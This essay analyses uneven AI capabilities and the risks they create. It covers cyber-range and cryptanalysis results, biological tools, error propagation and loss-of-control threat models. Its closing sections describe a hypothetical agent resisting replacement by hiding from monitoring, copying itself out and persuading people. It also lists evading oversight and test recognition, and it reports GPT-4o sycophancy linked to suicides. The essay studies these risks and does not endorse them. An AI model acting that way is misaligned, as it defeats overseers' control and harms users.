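Even when a strong common factor links scores across models, a single model can be much better at some tasks than others. If every model is excellent at algebra and poor at judging its own mistakes, and both abilities improve from year to year, the two scores will correlate almost perfectly. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* found a similar pattern in six AI systems, whose capabilities varied more between cognitive dimensions than between model families. When systems from rival companies have the same weaknesses, those weaknesses probably have a common cause.

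Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, trace the weak spots to missing training data. The internet holds vast amounts of writing but very little record of how people notice an error, change their approach or guess what a friend is feeling, so models have few examples of such thinking to learn from. In one example, leading models of late 2025 were asked for a web page for practising three simple chess endings. They wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, then filled it with positions that break the rules of chess. The models could have checked the positions with chess software the page had already loaded, but they didn't.

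To support the argument, Mineault and colleagues used a classification by Liu and colleagues that sorts mental abilities into three tiers by how far AI research has progressed on them. They found that the benchmarks published with three leading models mostly didn't cover the lowest tier, which includes flexible thinking, empathy and lifelong learning. Large collections of brain recordings also covered it poorly, concentrating on vision and language. This evidence is suggestive but partly circular, because the lowest tier consists of abilities that Liu and colleagues had already labelled "rarely explored" in AI research. It also fits another explanation, that these abilities are hard to test and hard to build for the same reasons. Mineault and colleagues propose training models on eye movements, on people thinking aloud and on brain activity. Their case would be much stronger if that training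 filled the gaps in the models' abilities and more ordinary text did not.

Training methods can add to the unevenness. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works well for mathematics and code, which a program can mark easily and reliably, but it works badly for a eulogy or a business plan. Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest that such training may make models more jagged, and that more or different text in the first stage of training may make them less so. They offer both as possibilities to test.

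Krakauer's data also fit this idea. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when this kind of training spread. But the second figure comes from only four models, and correlations also fall when the models compared are closer in ability. METR's November 2026 tests fit the idea better, since models did well at coding and optimisation, which a program can mark, and poorly at designing evaluations, which only people could judge.

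The balance between skills also depends on each laboratory's choices. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models from ten laboratories on repairing software and on graduate-level science questions. The two scores correlated at 0.72, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other, and the strength of the link differed fivefold between laboratories. Anthropic three times released a model that leaned towards coding, and each time the lean had disappeared by the next release. A shift at DeepSeek has lasted four releases. Amin attributes lasting shifts to the first stage of training and temporary ones to later stages. Giving a model more computing time to answer also shifted the balance by 7.8 percentage points, without retraining.

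Getting stronger does not by itself make a model's performance more even. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many distinct ideas as they could produce on each of 155 scientific questions. Weak models gave a few ideas on every question, while strong ones gave very many on some and hardly any on others. Some of this wider spread is to be expected, because a count of ideas cannot go below zero but has no upper limit. But general creativity scores also did not fully predict how models ranked on scientific creativity. The two correlated at 0.76, and OpenAI's models did relatively better on general questions while Anthropic's did relatively better on scientific ones.

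Longer time horizons have not made performance more even either. Mineault and colleagues report that the 50% horizon, the length of task at which models succeed half the time, grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. The 80% horizon remained about a fifth as long throughout, so success kept falling off at the same relative rate as tasks got longer.

### A small network with known gaps

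In a large model, nobody knows exactly which intermediate skills a task requires, so it is hard to tell why the model fails. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem by inventing a game in which every correct answer can be calculated. In each round, the network sees a board with four weights, each placed in one of five slots. The lower-level task is to add up the weights in each slot. The higher-level task is to predict the type of the next board, which depends only on the total in slot 1 and on a hidden switch that earlier boards have turned on or off.

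Tsiokos trained small networks on the prediction alone and then checked what they had learned about the totals. A simple reading program could recover the slot-1 total from a network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the totals for the other four slots only 5–10% of the time. The networks had learned little of addition beyond the part their task rewarded.

Their predictions were jagged too. The average error was tiny, but on some constructed sequences the network was as wrong as it would have been with the switch in the wrong position. The boards it misread clustered close to the totals where one type turns into another. When Tsiokos supplied the exact totals in a convenient format, the network misread at most 2 of the 24,435 possible boards. With the same totals written as plain numbers, it misread between 10 and 317. Some failures remained even with perfect totals, so gaps in the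 lower skill explain only part of the jaggedness.

The networks saw all five slots throughout, so missing data does not fully explain the gaps in what they learned. What they learned depended on what the final task used. Training a language model only on final answers might leave similar gaps in the skills needed to produce them, but nobody has yet run this test on a large system.

### Specialists against generalists

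The studies of common factors include almost no specialised systems, which affects the correlations they find. Suppose four language models score 20, 30, 40 and 50 at chess and 50, 60, 70 and 80 at translation. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. Add a chess engine that scores 100 at chess and 0 at translation, and the correlation drops to −0.74. Depth and breadth go together among general-purpose systems, but not when the sample also includes specialised ones.

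Whether general or specialised models are stronger varies by area. In language processing, general models overtook specialised ones several years ago. According to Epoch AI, programs trained simply to predict the next word of web text outdid those built for particular language tasks. The same happened soon afterwards in competition mathematics. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, after people had translated the questions into a formal language. In 2025 a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, scored 35 on that year's problems while working in ordinary English. The problems differed, and the Gemini version had extra training in mathematics, so its breadth cannot fully explain the higher score.

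Language models are less suited to predicting protein structures and weather, because ordinary text contains little of the information needed. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, learned from decades of weather data to predict the next map of the atmosphere from the current one. A general assistant can still run AlphaFold as a tool and explain the result. Together, the two systems have both depth and breadth, although the assistant itself has learned nothing about how proteins fold.

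Combining systems can also help when they are all general. Mathur and colleagues built teams from the leading models on their test, and the models in each team combined their knowledge and built on one another's suggestions. The teams produced more valid ideas than any single model, partly because they used more computing time and partly because the models were strong in different subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, did well in the physics of solids and liquids, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in neuroscience.

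A developer might instead try to make a specialist from a general model, either by training a small model on the large one's answers in a single area or by deleting the internal parts that the area does not use. Both would be easy if each skill had its own part of the model. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that human labels are a poor guide to where such parts might be, so a developer who tried to remove "social reasoning" might find no distinct part to delete. They sorted their 13 tasks into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, and tested whether a model's scores on some tasks in a group helped predict its scores on the others. The groups gave no reliable advantage, and about 15% of random groupings of the same sizes did at least as well.

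In Tsiokos's networks, the totals that the prediction did not need faded, so training for a narrow purpose can remove unneeded skills by itself. But when Tsiokos took a component that calculated all five totals perfectly and trained it further on the prediction, a single update introduced errors unless the training signal was blocked from reaching the component. A specialist extracted from a general model could therefore lose accuracy in skills that it still needs. These networks are very small, and none of them started as a general model, so extraction from a large language model may go better or worse.

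### When the one area is AI research

Most narrow systems stay narrow because nothing they do changes what AI systems can do. A chess engine that wins more games does not improve any other program. Skill at AI research is the exception behind I. J. Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion. The argument has three premises:

1. A system becomes very good at AI research, whatever its level elsewhere.
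2. Its work produces better AI systems than people would have produced without it.
3. The better systems gain in areas outside AI research.

If all three hold, a narrow system could lead to broad ones. Suppose the Specialist's one strong area is AI research. At a threshold of 50, its breadth is 1 and may never rise. But it might help build successors that pass in all ten areas, and its own breadth score doesn't measure that effect.

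AI research involves several areas of ability, though the first premise treats it as one. Researchers have to choose a question, write code, run experiments, judge the results and decide what to try next. Models' weakness at designing evaluations matters more in this work than in many other jobs, because a system that cannot design a good test may build a successor that scores higher without being better, and fail to notice. But METR found the newest models better at designing evaluations, and if this weakness keeps shrinking with each release, it may not hold up research for long.

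Even with every skill in place, experiments take time. Suppose coding takes 60% of a project and waiting for experiments takes 40%. A system that codes ten times as fast cuts the project to 46% of its original length, 6% for coding and 40% for waiting, so it goes a little over twice as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times as fast. But researchers would work differently if code took almost no effort. They could prepare more carefully, combine several questions in one run or replace a large experiment with many small ones. Ruan and colleagues give some reason to think that small experiments can be informative about large models. They studied only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and used them to forecast abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models.

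Computing power limits the second premise in another way. Within a family of models, Ruan and colleagues found, the general component S follows

S ≈ θ log(C) + ν

where C is the computing power used in training, and θ and ν differ from family to family. Each tenfold increase in C adds the same amount to S, so steady progress through computing power alone becomes ever more expensive. An AI researcher cannot conjure up chips, but it can look for methods that raise θ or ν and so get more from the chips that exist. Sceptics can answer that finding those methods takes trial runs, which use the same chips. With capacity for ten trials and a thousand ideas, progress depends on picking the right ten, and that again requires judgement. How much more a better researcher could get out of a fixed stock of chips is probably the main point of disagreement, and existing benchmark scores cannot settle it.

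The case for the third premise depends on whether we are in the deep world or the contingent one. In the deep world, the premise follows almost at once, because whatever makes the successor better makes it better at everything. In the contingent world, Epoch AI expects developers to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark. The argument can still hold there, because much of what developers pay for is collecting examples, writing practice problems and building programs to mark them, and a strong AI researcher could do that work for one area after another. Breadth would then come from repeated effort instead of one general ability.

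Progress would be much quicker in some areas than in others because of the data available. A system can write a million programming exercises and check the answers itself, but it cannot invent reliable records of how nurses calm frightened patients or how a new alloy behaves after ten years in seawater. If Mineault and colleagues are right that the remaining weaknesses are in areas where people leave little recorded data, someone would have to record people at work or measure their brains, and faster coding would hardly speed up that work. A successor system could become superhuman at every task a computer can mark while still lagging at other tasks.

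People also have a say at each step, because somebody has to give the system computing power, let it train a successor and choose which areas to improve. A company that wanted only better chip designs could stop once it had them. But commercial pressure mostly favors broader systems, because customers want one model that can do many things.

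## Risks from systems that are only deep or only wide

Most narrow systems will never help build a broader successor, but some could still do serious harm. If a system has one dangerous skill, people can use that skill even if the system is useless at everything else. A wide but shallow system can be dangerous because many people rely on it and it makes mistakes in places they don't expect.

### The argument that one skill is enough

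*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an opinion piece in Transformer, objects to treating AGI as the point at which AI becomes a serious threat, because people who think AGI is distant or badly defined may then ignore dangers that don't depend on it. Its main example is an expert with bad intentions, who would need only a model with powerful biological abilities to develop a new weapon. However, the article considers AGI necessary for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems.

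The argument needs three premises:

1. Some serious harms are rare mainly because few people have a particular skill.
2. An AI system can have that skill while lacking most others.
3. People who want to cause the harm can supply everything else.

If all three conditions hold for some harm, strong capability in one area is enough to cause it, and a measure of breadth would not reveal the risk. For example, the Specialist passes one area in ten and has the lowest average of the three invented systems, whether its strong area is chess or breaking into computers.

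How much a spike matters depends on how many people lack only the skill it supplies. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack that requires a certain skill. A hundred of them have everything else they need, but only one of those hundred has the skill. A system that supplies it raises the number of capable attackers from 1 to 100. If 90 of the hundred already had the skill, the same system would add only ten. The other 900 people gain nothing in either case, because they lack something else they need. Capability benchmarks do not measure how many people are in each of these groups.

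Stockfish and AlphaFold are each extremely good at one thing and incapable of most others, but this doesn't mean that every dangerous skill can exist alone. Chess has fixed rules and a fully visible board. Breaking into a company's network may require programming, reading documentation and planning over many hours, and a system that is good at all of those is already fairly broad.

The main objection is to the last premise. Serious attacks require several skills, and they meet obstacles outside AI, such as the cost of equipment, the difficulty of secrecy and the people defending the target. The usual reply is that the user already has many of the missing skills, which is persuasive for experienced attackers but much less so for beginners. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) expects language models with hazardous biological knowledge to give "considerable" help to highly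 skilled individuals and moderately capable groups, but only moderate help to novices. These are hypotheses rather than measurements, but they fit the example above, since someone who lacks one thing gains more from being given it than someone who lacks five.

Transformer also suggests that narrow AI could help non-experts build a dirty bomb. This case is weaker than that of the malicious biologist, because a non-expert usually lacks materials and practical experience as well as knowledge. A wealthy government can supply the other resources, but it can often hire people with the missing skill instead of relying on AI. The argument is therefore strongest for skilled people and small groups who have most of what they need but can't recruit someone with the missing skill.

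### Breaking into a hardened network

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The results bear on whether one system can combine the skills an attack needs. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak route for models to find. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

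Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that each model started on a computer with no login credentials for the company's systems. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
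|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models planned their attacks, linked many steps together and recovered when something failed. They also formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks. One system supplied all these skills, which weakens the objection that attacks need a combination of skills, at least for the technical part.

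The Astra results depended on the models' breadth. Zorz describes both models as general-purpose, and their work drew on programming, cryptography and knowledge of operating systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. The Astra results are evidence that depth in a dangerous area matters, but not that a narrow system would have been enough.

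They also reveal little about obstacles outside AI, because the test removed most of them. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. Some standard protections were off for technical reasons, and the network was smaller than most real ones. A configuration error gave the models more access than AISI intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models effectively started with a foothold inside the network.

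Other limits could make the results understate what the models can do. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models might do more with better software around them, a larger budget or human guidance. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which the one-skill argument depends on most.

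The models are improving. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier network, which was small and weakly defended. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Less than eight months later, two models had beaten a much harder network in every completed run.

Tests on real software and hardware show similar gains but a clearer limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

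### Finding a flaw in a signature scheme

Cryptography is closer to a one-skill case, because the difficult part is often a single mathematical idea. HAWK, which was a candidate for a US standard, is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Such schemes prove that a message or website is authentic. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK after expert reviewers had spent two years looking for weaknesses.

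HAWK's security depends on a mathematical structure called a lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but they did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK. The model found one, which reduced the expected computation needed to recover the secret key of a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on larger keys are still impractical, but HAWK's keys would have to be twice as large to give the security its designers had promised.

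The one Anthropic researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but did not specialise in the kind of cryptography that HAWK uses. The researcher mostly advised it on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The model supplied the scarce skill and the researcher supplied most of the rest, as the one-skill argument requires. But the researcher also had money and software for running many copies of the model together, which a lone attacker might lack.

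A second result in the same announcement shows a limit on what a non-expert can do. The model made an attack on a weakened version of AES, one of the world's most widely used ciphers, 200 to 800 times faster. At first it kept responding that improvement was impossible, and a researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new. The attack requires far too much computation to run, so nobody could test it directly, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because it could run from start to finish on a computer.

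An attacker who lacks a skill often can't judge the advice of an AI system that has it. They don't need to if they can find out whether the advice works by trying it. An attack on a computer usually shows this within minutes. A flawed plan for a physical attack may fail only after months of work, and the attacker may never learn why.

Neither result put anyone at risk. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that the AES attack does not work on the full cipher, that nobody had deployed HAWK, and that HAWK's designers withdrew it after reviewing the findings. Like the hacking results, these show an unusually strong skill in a general-purpose system. The model read earlier research, wrote code, ran experiments and passed messages between copies of itself. A program trained only on lattices might also find such a symmetry, but nobody has shown that one can.

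### Specialised biological models

Biology is a better test of whether a narrow system can be dangerous, because many AI tools in the field are narrow. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), general-purpose language models can help find and combine scientific information, plan experiments, write code and work out what went wrong. Specialised models predict or design biological molecules, and many of them, including AlphaFold, do not work in human language. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, calls these specialised models "a different threat surface" from language models. They can also speed up drug and vaccine development, so their makers have good reasons to keep improving them.

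RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 57 leading AI biological tools by their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were rated "Red", the highest level of concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they need individual assessment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous are fully open source, which matches 8 of the 13 Red tools. Anyone can download an open tool and run it privately, so its developer cannot watch for misuse or withdraw access.

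A rating of this kind describes what a tool could contribute. It does not measure how much the tool would help a real attacker, which researchers disagree about. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) summarises two views. One is that current biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk. The other is that AI will very probably give significant help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. The dispute is hard to resolve because few robust models of the risk exist.

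A specialised biological model produces only a prediction or a design, so the user must know what to ask for, recognise a useful answer and do skilled laboratory work. An expert might manage this, but a beginner probably could not. The one-skill argument therefore applies to these models mainly when the user is already a capable biologist, and few people are.

General-purpose assistants can explain things to a beginner and help with many stages of a project, but early ones were not very good at any stage. A RAND study from that period found that the language models then available did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. This is useful evidence about wide but shallow systems, but it does not apply to the much deeper general-purpose models of late 2026.

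The two kinds of system can also work together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that general-purpose agents can already choose and operate some specialised biological tools, and warns that this may reduce the expertise a user needs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers are adding chat interfaces to biological and chemical software so that inexpert users can run it. Little research has examined how much easier this makes the tools to use, and the effect on overall risk is unclear, especially for novices.

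If such combinations work well, the person has to provide less. An evaluator who tested the narrow tool and the assistant separately might find that only experts can use the tool and that the assistant cannot design anything, and miss what the two can do together.

### Errors in a system that everyone uses

A wide system can cause harm without having a dangerous skill. The Generalist scores 55 in every area, so it can do little that an ordinary skilled person can't, but people might use it for tax returns, medical questions and building plans. If it answers ten million questions a day and makes a serious mistake in 1% of them, it makes 100,000 serious mistakes a day, even though a user sees one in only every hundred answers on average.

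Copies of the same model also tend to repeat the same mistakes. If a thousand accountants each misread a different tax rule, their errors are scattered and a colleague may well notice them. If all thousand rely on one model that misreads a rule, every client affected by that rule files a return with the same error. An accountant who asks a second copy to check the work may get the same wrong answer.

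Wide use can spread a system's harmful tendencies as well as its wrong answers. An article in Transformer cites the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a tendency to flatter and agree with users, which may have played a significant role in several suicides. The article treats this sycophancy as a sign of strong powers of persuasion, which would make it a danger of depth. It seems closer to a propensity than a capability, since an assistant needs no special skill to encourage a harmful idea by agreeing with it. The potential damage grows with the number of people who confide in the same assistant.

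Mistakes matter less if users know where to expect them. Users of an uneven system often don't know this, because a task it handles badly can look much like one it handles well.

### The 2023 experiment with consultants

The best-known evidence of this problem comes from a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

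Some consultants did 18 realistic product-development tasks that the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's abilities. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average than those without it and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher. Other consultants were given a business problem chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. On that problem, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

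Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* cites their experiment as the most direct evidence that AI can help with some realistic tasks and make results worse on others that look similar. The consultants were trained professionals, and most of those who worked without GPT-4 solved the difficult problem, so many of the failures among those who used it probably came from trusting it rather than a lack of ability.

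The experiment cannot show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the losses come from a single problem that the researchers chose so that the model would fail. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and current models might well solve that problem. But deeper models also have limits, and users must find them again after each release.

### Reliability that users cannot see

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans tries to explain when people should use a system whose weak spots they can't see. He compares the system to a bridge whose planks rest on pylons. The pylons are tasks the system has mastered, and the planks sag more where the pylons are farther apart.

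Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. A person crossing it spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who considers anything above 6 metres unsafe would have reason to stay off, even though the bridge looks fine by the simple average. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres and the weighted average to 3.4 metres. This makes the whole bridge safer, but people still spend 80% of the crossing on its weaker parts.

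The formal model gives the benefit of using the system on a task as

U = 1 − σ²/q

where σ² is the expected squared error on that task and q is the user's tolerance for error. A perfect answer is worth 1, and doing without the system is worth 0. Tolerance is low when mistakes are costly or hard to check. If λ is the density of mastered tasks, the average error is 1/(3λ). A user who knows only this average should adopt the system if

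R = 3λq ≥ 1

R is the user's tolerance divided by the average error. The average benefit to this "blind" user is 1 − 1/R. A user who can see the error on each task does better by using the system only where U is positive. The table gives the average benefit per task, calculated from Gans's formulas:

| R | User who knows only the average | User who sees the error on each task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (does not use it) | 0.18 |
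| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Knowing where the errors are is most valuable for a mediocre system. At R = 1, a user without this knowledge gains nothing on average, while one who has it gets about a third of the benefit of perfect answers. At R = 4, the difference almost disappears. A hospital tolerates much less error than a student using the same system, so its R is lower and it needs this information more.

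The blind user in the model is cautious and knows the true average error. People over-trust a system when they underestimate that average. Suppose the true R is 0.75, but a benchmark captures only half of the error users encounter. A user who relies on the benchmark will estimate R at 1.5 and expect to gain 0.33 per task, but will lose 0.33 per task after adopting the system.

Users can learn from experience which tasks a system does well, but Gans shows that they learn slowly when there are many kinds of task or when reliability changes sharply between similar ones. People who stop using the system for a type of task after one bad result also never find out if it has improved.

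The model explains how misplaced trust can arise but does not measure how common it is. It assumes that mastered tasks are scattered at random along a line and that the system makes the best possible guess between them. Real systems do not fit these assumptions neatly, and their weaknesses cluster in ways an attentive user might learn to recognise.

### Ratings of risk by task

In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues examined how the danger of relying on AI varies within one field. They asked six leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations. Each model gave one score from 0 to 5 for the time or money an expert would save by using AI, and another for the added risk. Human experts checked some of the ratings and mostly agreed with them.

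Average savings ranged from 2.70 to 4.13 across occupations and average risk from 1.50 to 4.16, so jobs differed more in risk than in savings. Savings were almost the same for health informatics specialists (3.71) and document management specialists (3.74), but risk was 3.58 for health informatics and 2.69 for document management. For information security engineers, risk clearly exceeded savings on nearly half of the tasks. One of these was monitoring networks for intrusions, where a single missed warning can be disastrous and a human reviewer may not spot a subtle mistake in time.

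These ratings are the models' own estimates of risk, not counts of errors or accidents. A model that doesn't detect its own weaknesses would underrate the risk of the tasks they affect, and the six models may miss some of the same weaknesses. The results are still a reason to judge trust task by task rather than for a whole occupation, because a program that is safe for one of an engineer's tasks may be a poor choice for another.

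### Modest help with many kinds of misuse

A shallow system can also help people do harm by saving them time on tasks they already know how to do. Suppose a fraudster can write 20 convincing messages a day and one in a thousand succeeds, so the fraudster succeeds about once every 50 days. An assistant that is no better at deception but can write 2,000 messages a day would raise that to about two successes a day.

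Recent cyberattacks follow this pattern. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining hacking software meant for security testing with cheap, capable open models. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no capabilities beyond those of a typical attacker. Only the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks changed.

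An attacker needs less depth when defences are weak. It doesn't have to be able to defeat a hardened network like Zero Energy to break into a company that has exposed its password. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes several cases from the summer of 2026 in which models from four companies reached real systems during security tests. In most of these cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

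Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, notes that in the autumn software makers were repairing flaws much faster, but experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. A growing share of attackers may have been using AI without causing many more successful attacks, or the rise may have come later.

### How the risks change as systems get deeper

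Greater depth reduces harm from a system's errors but increases harm from misuse, because attackers also want the system to get things right. Chawla and colleagues distinguish between risks from a system's errors and risks from people who misuse or attack it. They argue that errors may become less of a problem as models improve, while malicious use persists or grows. In their ratings, most of the models flagged a risk of malicious use in 12% of the low-risk tasks, 77% of the medium-risk tasks and all 74 high-risk tasks. These ratings support the distinction but cannot show a trend, because they cover a single point in time. AISI's tests provide better evidence that the potential for misuse is growing.

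Errors should become rarer for each task, but the total number can still rise. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1% while people use the system ten times as much, the number of errors doubles. People may also become less careful. Suppose a program gets 5% of its drafts wrong and a reviewer catches four out of five mistakes, so 1% of drafts go out with an error. An improved version gets only 1% wrong, but the reviewer comes to trust it and stops checking. Then 1% of drafts still go out with an error, and they may now reach hospitals that would not have used the earlier version.

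The risk of misuse changes differently because a system's usefulness to attackers depends on the skills they already have. If hacking is one of the Generalist's ten areas, about half of all skilled hackers would learn little from it at its score of 55, though it could still save them time. At 95, it would outperform nearly all of them. Above the human range, it could find attacks that no defender has anticipated, as the HAWK result suggests.

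Defenders can use the same depth. Anthropic's model found the flaw in HAWK before anyone relied on the scheme, and software makers have used AI to find and repair weaknesses at record rates. But an official at the NCSC has argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake and crashes the target's computers, whereas a hospital that lets an agent repair its network could lose access to patient records.

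## Risks that need many skills at once

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as situations in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. In the version researchers discuss most, a system actively resists the people who try to correct it. People who misuse an AI system can make up for the skills it lacks, but people trying to correct it won't knowingly help it. The system therefore seems to need many skills of its own, each strong enough to beat a capable opponent.

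### The argument from many obstacles

Suppose an AI agent finds out that its developer plans to replace it, and acts to keep itself running. It has to hide its preparations from the developer's monitoring, copy itself to outside computers, find money to pay for them, and persuade people to do whatever it cannot. When part of the plan fails, it has to notice and find another way. It will also meet people whose job is to stop it, such as security engineers, fraud investigators and the staff who check identities at cloud computing companies. The agent might get past only one of them if it had a single brilliant skill, and none if it were mediocre at everything.

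An AI system trying to gain power would also need a wide range of skills because people who discover the attempt can disconnect machines, freeze accounts and search for copies. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system would work to defeat whatever people did to stop it. Carlsmith treats this resistance as a reason for special concern.

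Recovering from setbacks makes a large difference to an attempt's chance of success. The table shows that chance for an attempt with six stages, all of which must succeed, assuming each stage has the same, independent chance of success.

| Chance of success per try | One try at each stage | Two tries at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% | 94% |

The right-hand column assumes that opponents learn nothing from a failed attempt. If one failure alerts them, the agent may lose progress it had already made. On the other hand, the stages are probably not independent. A system that is good at one is often good at the others, which makes complete success more likely than the table suggests for the same average skill.

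### Which skills belong to the set

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names seven relevant capabilities: planning and acting autonomously, deception, inferring what people believe, situational awareness, evading oversight, persuasion, and making and maintaining copies of itself. A system with situational awareness can use information about itself and its circumstances, for example to recognise that it is taking a test. A system would have to use several of these capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough, or at what level.

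Other lists differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes earning or seizing money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing AI research. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) draws eight properties from published accounts of how control might fail. Only autonomous action and persuasion appear on all three lists. Some of the eight properties are closer to tendencies than skills, such as goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere. This could lead a system to resist people, but it wouldn't make the system better at resisting them.

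Uuk and colleagues then judged the quality of 19 experimental studies of these properties. They rated the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. The rating is not an estimate of probability. For most of the properties, the studies gave weak evidence that AI systems have them, but the studies of replication contradicted each other, and the evidence on situational awareness was slightly against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* differs on situational awareness, noting that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. The two views are partly compatible, because a model may recognise a test without knowing much about itself, and Uuk and colleagues gave weight to the possibility that models had merely memorised facts about themselves.

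These studies cover models released up to mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described long autonomous operation as out of reach, because agents lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to obstacles. The longer time horizons that METR measured in November make that assessment somewhat less reassuring, though software tasks have no opponent who changes the defenses while the agent is working. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described current capabilities as insufficient for loss of control, and existing experiments as evidence about its components.

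### How much the outcome demands

The number of skills needed also depends on how bad the outcome is. In 2025, RAND researchers described in Scientific American what an AI would need to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems such as the means to launch nuclear weapons, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and keep going after society started to collapse. They concluded that an AI missing any of these four would fail.

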